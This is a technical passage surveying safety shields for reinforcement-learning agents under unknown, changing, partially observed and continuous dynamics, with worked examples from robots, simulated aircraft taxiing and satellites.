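Both the adaptive shield and the one for fixed datasets require the designer to know the graph, meaning which transitions have a positive probability. Data alone cannot support a guarantee over unlimited time. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that has shown only tails. If heads has any positive probability, it will eventually appear with probability 1, and if not, it never will, but no finite run of tails is enough to tell which is true.

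Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also test their shield without a known graph, assuming instead that every transition that exists has at least a minimum probability p_min. Once the lower bounds for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other next state is possible. If p_min is 0.01, the chance of missing a given transition in 1,000 trials is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If p_min is 0.0001, that chance can be as high as about 90 percent. The assumption therefore matters most for rare events, where it is also hardest to justify. An unknown graph also reduces confidence because any state might follow any other, which gives more than 21 million possible transitions per action in the maze with 4,624 states.

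### When the environment changes

The proof for the robust shield allows the adversary to choose new probabilities after every step. The guarantee therefore holds even if the environment changes, as long as the probabilities stay within the learned intervals. If the slip probability rises from 2 to 5 percent as the wheels wear down, it is still within the Hoeffding interval from 1,000 trials but outside the Clopper–Pearson one. After a million trials, even the Hoeffding interval ends below 2.2 percent. More data make the shield less restrictive, but the guarantee then covers smaller changes, so a designer who expects wear should widen the intervals.

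Continued learning can react too slowly when the environment changes. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, and their program counts old and new transitions equally. Suppose the robot has slipped in 2 percent of 10,000 trials, and then an oil spill raises the probability of slipping to 10 percent. After another 1,000 trials, the combined frequency is about 2.7 percent, and the 99 percent Hoeffding interval ends at 4.3 percent, well below the true 10 percent.

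If the program used only the latest 1,000 trials, the interval would include the new probability after about 360 trials on the oil. Until then, the shield would still underestimate the danger. In the years without oil, its margin would have been 5.1 percentage points instead of 1.6.

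## Guarantees when the state is hidden, misread or continuous

The shields described so far look up the current state in a finite model. In a real factory, shelves may hide a transporter, a camera may give the wrong position for the robot, and speeds and distances can take any value in a range. A shield can still work if it computes with sets of states instead of single states, but it then restricts the agent more or guarantees less.

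### Every state the agent could be in

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. For each state s, the model gives the probability O(z | s) of each observation z. From its past actions and observations, the agent can compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in. The belief support B is the set of states that have a positive probability under the belief. After action a and observation z, the new support is

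B′ = all states s′ with O(z | s′) > 0 and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a six-by-six grid with a slippery floor. Each move takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot starts in the top left corner, and an obstacle is in the fifth cell of the top row. After one move east, the robot is in the second or third cell, and its noisy sensor may not reveal which.

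| Actual cell | Where another move east leads |
|---|---|
| Second | Third cell or fourth cell |
| Third | Fourth cell or, with probability 0.2, the obstacle |

If the sensor gives no information, the second move east has a collision risk of 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. An absolute shield blocks this move because a collision is possible from one of the two cells. Moving south avoids every obstacle from either cell.

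A shield cannot guarantee safety by checking each possible state separately. Suppose the robot has entered one of two passages that look the same and must turn at the end. One has a pit on the left, the other on the right. The robot could turn safely if it knew which passage it was in, but neither direction is safe in both. The shield therefore has to block earlier actions that could leave the robot unable to tell the passages apart.

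*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) achieves this by computing winning supports instead of winning states. The shield allows an action only if every support that can follow it, one for each possible observation, is also winning. The exact probabilities do not matter, as in an ordinary MDP with an acceptable risk of zero, so all beliefs with the same support allow the same actions.

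The drawback is the number of supports, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for a model with n states, or about 137 billion for a grid with 37 states. Carr and colleagues find winning supports with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. A positive safety threshold would be even harder to handle, because the shield would need the full beliefs, and there are infinitely many of those. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

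### Learning and planning with belief supports

The shield of Carr and colleagues also keeps the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer be certain of reaching its goal. The shield does not force the agent to go to the goal, but Carr and colleagues prove that the agent reaches it with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action. The proof gives no limit on the number of steps this takes.

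If the rule only forbids certain states, the designer can again use a graph with too many transitions, though this makes the shield stricter. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the graph has to be exact, because otherwise the only route to the goal might use a transition that does not exist.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with a simple learning algorithm and 5,000 training episodes. In some runs they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The numbers are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode:

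| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input helped it learn, but only the shield prevented violations. The shield also made rewards easier to find. In a maze with traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with one. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, the shield hardly improved the reward, because many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. When the shield blocked two of that agent's moves, the agent scanned the whole grid instead of moving, which reduced the number of places where the other robot could be.

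Sheng and colleagues used winning supports in a planner instead of a learner. Before each move, their planner simulates thousands of possible futures and chooses the action with the best average return. It represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. The shield can remove unsafe actions from the next decision before the simulations start, or it can also check every action inside the simulations. If it checks only the next decision, the planner may rate an action highly because of simulated futures that the shield would later forbid.

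The difference was large in a task where a rover had to cross a nine-by-nine grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. Without a shield, the rover earned an average return of 742 but encountered unsafe states 40 times per run. Shielding only the next decision eliminated these encounters, but the average return fell to −262. Shielding the simulations as well kept the encounters at zero and raised the average return to 905. Planning took about a second per move in each case.

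The particles weaken the guarantee. If a dangerous state has a probability of 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 particles misses it about 37 percent of the time, and the shield may then allow an action that is unsafe in that state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a large sample. A designer who knows the graph could instead compute the exact support alongside the particles.

To handle larger models, Sheng and colleagues divided the grid into rooms and computed winning supports for each room. This method handled a model with 1.2 million states, while the undivided computation failed to finish within an hour on one with 1,081. The divided version can be stricter because it may miss a safe route through a neighbouring room and back. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, apply the same idea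 to learning agents and allow an action only if every part's shield allows it. In the abstract, they report environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. Among the models whose full size they list, the gain was closer to a factor of five, from about 10,000 states to 49,000.

### When the camera misreads the state

Belief supports are of little use when the observations come from a neural network that classifies camera images. The network may occasionally confuse almost any two states, so the supports soon contain states that require opposite actions. In an aircraft-taxiing test in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, a support-based shield found no winning support and blocked almost every run from the first step.

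Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. The designer sets aside n images with known states, keeps them out of training, and gives each an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. For n = 825 and α = 0.05, the cut-off q is the 785th smallest score, since 0.95 · 826 rounds up to 785. For a new image, the prediction is the set of all states whose score would be at most q. If the new image comes from the same source as the 825 set aside, its score is equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the ranking, so the set contains the true state with probability at least 0.95. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the network makes mistakes.

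*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* combines these sets with an ordinary shield. The designer first computes a shield as if perception were perfect, allowing an action in a state if its minimal risk over the next few steps is at most λ. At run time, the conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state of the predicted set. Suppose the predicted set for an aircraft contains "on the centre line" and "left of the line". If the ordinary shield allows every steering command in the first state but forbids only "left" in the second, the conformal shield allows only "straight" and "right".

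With perfect perception, the risk can build up from step to step, as with any fixed cut-off per action, but over H steps it is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᴴ, provided that the shield always leaves at least one action. If the predicted set also contained the true state with probability at least 1 − α at every step, whatever had happened before, the probability of staying safe would be at least

((1 − α)(1 − λ))ᴴ

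Even with λ = 0, the bound over 30 steps is only 0.21 at a coverage of 0.95, and it rises to 0.86 at a coverage of 0.995. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the paper's experiments, the bound is 0.04 with perfect perception and 0.009 at a coverage of 0.95.

The paper proves the bound only for perfect perception, because conformal coverage is an average over images like those in the calibration set, and a shielded aircraft visits different states from those in which the images were taken. Suppose the predicted set misses the true state for 5 percent of calibration images, and all the misses occur near the edge of the taxiway, where a tenth of the images were taken. The miss rate near the edge is then 50 percent, so an aircraft that drifts there is far less protected than the 95 percent average coverage suggests. The paper proposes collecting new calibration images from shielded runs and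 repeating the process, but leaves this and a proof for imperfect perception to future work.

The experiments used a small wheeled robot in a simulator as a stand-in for the aircraft. A network used camera images to estimate the robot's state, one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Compared with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single estimate, the conformal shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. But the robot could get stuck when no action was allowed in every predicted state. With a coverage of 0.95, this was rare, and the robot completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. With 0.99 or 0.995, the predicted sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

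Robots get stuck for the same reason as in the two passages. The ordinary shield assumes that the agent will see its state clearly from the next step on, so it does not steer the agent away from places where the camera is unreliable. A stuck aircraft can stop or hand control to a person, which may be acceptable on a taxiway.

### Keeping track of uncertain beliefs

The interval POMDP shield from 2026 avoids the problem with calibration data by estimating a separate error rate for each state, because these rates do not change if the agent visits some states more often. The data give an interval for each rate, so the agent has a set of possible beliefs instead of a single one. The shield allows an action if, under every belief in the set, the ordinary shield would allow it with probability at least β.

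Suppose the robot is on the line with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise at the edge. The network now answers "line". It gives this answer with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 on the line, and between 0.2 and 0.4 at the edge. By Bayes' rule, the lowest probability that the robot is on the line is now

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. If steering left is safe only on the line, the shield allows it for β = 0.5 but not for β = 0.6.

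In larger models, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. The program therefore encloses it in a simpler set, defined by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. This approximation can only make the shield stricter.

This shield, unlike the conformal one, has a proof that covers the whole run. If each allowed action keeps the system in its safe set with probability at least γ, then, at the confidence level chosen for the data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, this bound is about 0.36 over 20 steps.

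The same paper compared the shields in 200 simulated taxiing runs per setting. With each shield adjusted to minimize failures, the results were:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Interval beliefs | 32% | 46% | 22% |

When tuned to complete as many runs as possible, the conformal shield completed 25 percent. A simpler shield, which tracked one belief using point estimates of the error rates, completed 38 percent. Neither rate would be acceptable for a real aircraft. In a pole-balancing task where the observations almost identified the state, every shield completed 97 to 99 percent of runs. Improving the camera or the network may therefore do more for safety than a more elaborate shield.

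### Reachable sets in continuous space

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so a program cannot list all its states. It can instead compute with whole regions. If the next state is f(x, u) + w, where x is the current state, u the command and w an unknown disturbance from a bounded set W, the reachable sets are

Rₖ₊₁ = all points f(x, u) + w with x in Rₖ and w in W

starting from the set R₀ of states that fit the current measurement. The shield accepts a command if none of these sets touches an unsafe region and a backup policy can keep the system safe afterwards.

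The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so programs enclose them in simpler ones. If the larger set avoids danger, so does the exact one. But the larger set may include dangerous states that the exact one does not, so the shield may reject safe commands. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. Boxes can grow quickly. For a swinging load, the set of possible positions and speeds rotates, in suitable units, around a fixed point. If a square set turns by 45 degrees per step and the program encloses it in a new upright square each time, the sides grow by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the exact set is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide.

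Zonotopes avoid this growth. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, and contains all points c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ with each ξᵢ between −1 and 1. The program rotates or stretches a zonotope by transforming the centre and each vector. It adds a disturbance that is itself a zonotope by adding the two centres and joining the two lists. Both operations are exact, so zonotopes suit linear models, although the lists grow with every step and eventually need shortening. Nonlinear models are approximated by linear ones, and the set must be enlarged to cover the approximation error.

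### Braking in front of a wall

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its actual acceleration differs from the command by up to 0.2 m/s² because of slopes and worn brakes, and its distance sensor is off by up to 0.1 metres. The agent proposes holding this speed for another second. The backup policy is full braking, a command of −1 m/s², so the robot decelerates at between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s².

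| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in the next second | 1.9 m | 2.1 m |
| Speed after that second | 1.8 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| Stopping distance from that speed | 1.35 m | 3.03 m |
| Total distance | 3.25 m | 5.13 m |

With the sensor error, the shield accepts the command if the measured distance is at least 5.23 metres. Without disturbance or sensor error, 4 metres would be enough.

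At a measured distance of 4.5 metres, the shield has to intervene, but it does not have to brake fully. Because commands are also continuous, it can choose the safe command closest to the agent's, which is called action projection. For a command u lasting one second, the highest possible speed afterwards is 2.2 + u, and the robot is certain to stop in time if

2 + (u + 0.2)/2 + (2.2 + u)²/1.6 + 0.1 ≤ 4.5

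The closest solution to the agent's choice of 0 is about −0.24 m/s², so the robot slows down gently.

With zonotopes and a linear model, the projection is easy to compute, because the command moves only the centre of the reachable set. To stay on the safe side of a flat boundary a · x ≤ b, the set has to satisfy

a · c(u) + |a · g₁| + … + |a · gₘ| ≤ b

where c(u) is the centre after command u. The condition is linear in u, so finding the closest safe command is a standard optimization problem that computers can solve quickly.

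### Bounded and unbounded noise

The braking guarantee is absolute because the disturbance is bounded. If the disturbance instead followed a normal distribution, every value would be possible, so the reachable set would be the whole space and an absolute shield would reject every command. The designer would then have to choose a bound and accept the probability that a disturbance exceeds it. With a bound of three standard deviations from the average, a disturbance would exceed it 0.27 percent of the time. With a new disturbance every second, the chance of exceeding that bound at least once in 1,000 seconds is about 93 percent.

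With a bound of six standard deviations, the chance is only about two in a million, but the agent has less freedom. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², full braking may slow the robot by only 0.4 m/s². Its stopping distance from 2 m/s is then 5 metres, compared with 2.5 metres for a bound of 0.2 m/s².

Reed and Lahijanian (2024) assume bounded noise in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* because a system with unbounded noise eventually leaves any bounded region with probability 1. Some controllers estimate the size of the disturbance while running instead of assuming the worst from the start. Könighofer and colleagues warn in their survey that a system controlled this way is temporarily unsafe if the disturbance suddenly grows.

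### Systems that switch between modes

Many machines combine continuous motion with discrete modes, such as "accelerate" and "cruise". A hybrid automaton models such a machine with differential equations for each mode and conditions for switching between modes. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the most permissive shield is undecidable for these systems, meaning that no algorithm can compute it for every such system. Practical methods restrict the models or use a stricter shield.

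In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) describe an enforcer that analyses the automaton at run time and can act between two steps of the controller. In their example, a car starts 95 metres behind another that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. A faulty controller accelerates too often, so the gap falls below the limit without correction. The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 metres. It later blocks another acceleration and, after 10.67 seconds, inserts a command to slow down when the controller has issued none. These changes keep the gap above 10 metres. The method uses no probabilities, so its guarantee depends on the equations describing both cars correctly.

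### Cells with interval probabilities

To limit a probability in a continuous space, a designer can divide the space into cells and treat each cell as a state. The taxiing and pole-balancing tests used this method, but their guarantees cover only the resulting finite model. Reed and Lahijanian extend the guarantee to the continuous system by using an interval MDP, whose bounds on transition probabilities must hold for every point in a cell.

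They also learn the system's dynamics from recorded transitions instead of assuming that the designer knows them. To predict the next state, they combine a neural network with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates its own error. If the true dynamics are smooth enough, the prediction error stays below a computable limit with high probability.

The program moves each whole cell through the learned function, adds the noise, and checks where the result lands after allowing for the prediction error. Suppose that for 70 percent of noise values the moved cell lies entirely inside cell A, and for the other 30 percent it overlaps both A and its neighbour B. The probability of reaching A is between 0.7 and 1, and the probability of reaching B is between 0 and 0.3. The program widens these intervals slightly because the prediction error may exceed its limit.

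The shield removes every action after which the probability of breaking the rule could reach a limit p under the worst transition probabilities and the agent's worst later choices. If this would remove every action in a cell, Reed and Lahijanian keep the safest one and mark the cell as unverified. From every verified cell, the total probability of breaking the rule is below p whatever the agent does.

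They describe the result as the maximal set of safe policies, but it does not contain every safe policy. In the two-aisle example with p = 0.6, the shield forbids driving on in either aisle, although a policy that drives on only in the left one has a total risk of 0.5.

Reed and Lahijanian tested the method with p = 0.05 on a system with two variables and on a simulated Earth-observing satellite with six:

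| | Two variables | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build the interval MDP | 16 minutes | 17 hours |
| Time to compute the shield | Under 1 second | Under 5 minutes |
| Rule | Always avoid obstacles and stay in the region | Stay safe for the next two one-minute steps |
| Simulated runs with a shield | No violations from a million starting points | All 1,000 satellites survived ten orbits |

Without a shield, all 1,000 satellites failed, mostly because they ran out of power. But the guarantee for the satellite covers only two minutes at a time, and for 20.4 percent of cells the program could not verify any action. When Reed and Lahijanian required the satellite to stay safe forever, the program found no safe action in any cell. They suspect that the six variables leave out something important, such as the direction in which the reaction wheels spin.

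Smaller cells would narrow the intervals, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The satellite model has 51,450 cells, even though the range of each variable is divided into only about six parts. Halving the width of every cell would multiply the number of cells by 4 in a model with two variables, but by 64 in the satellite model, which has six, to about 3.3 million. Even if computing time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, building the satellite's interval MDP would take about 45 days instead of 17 hours.
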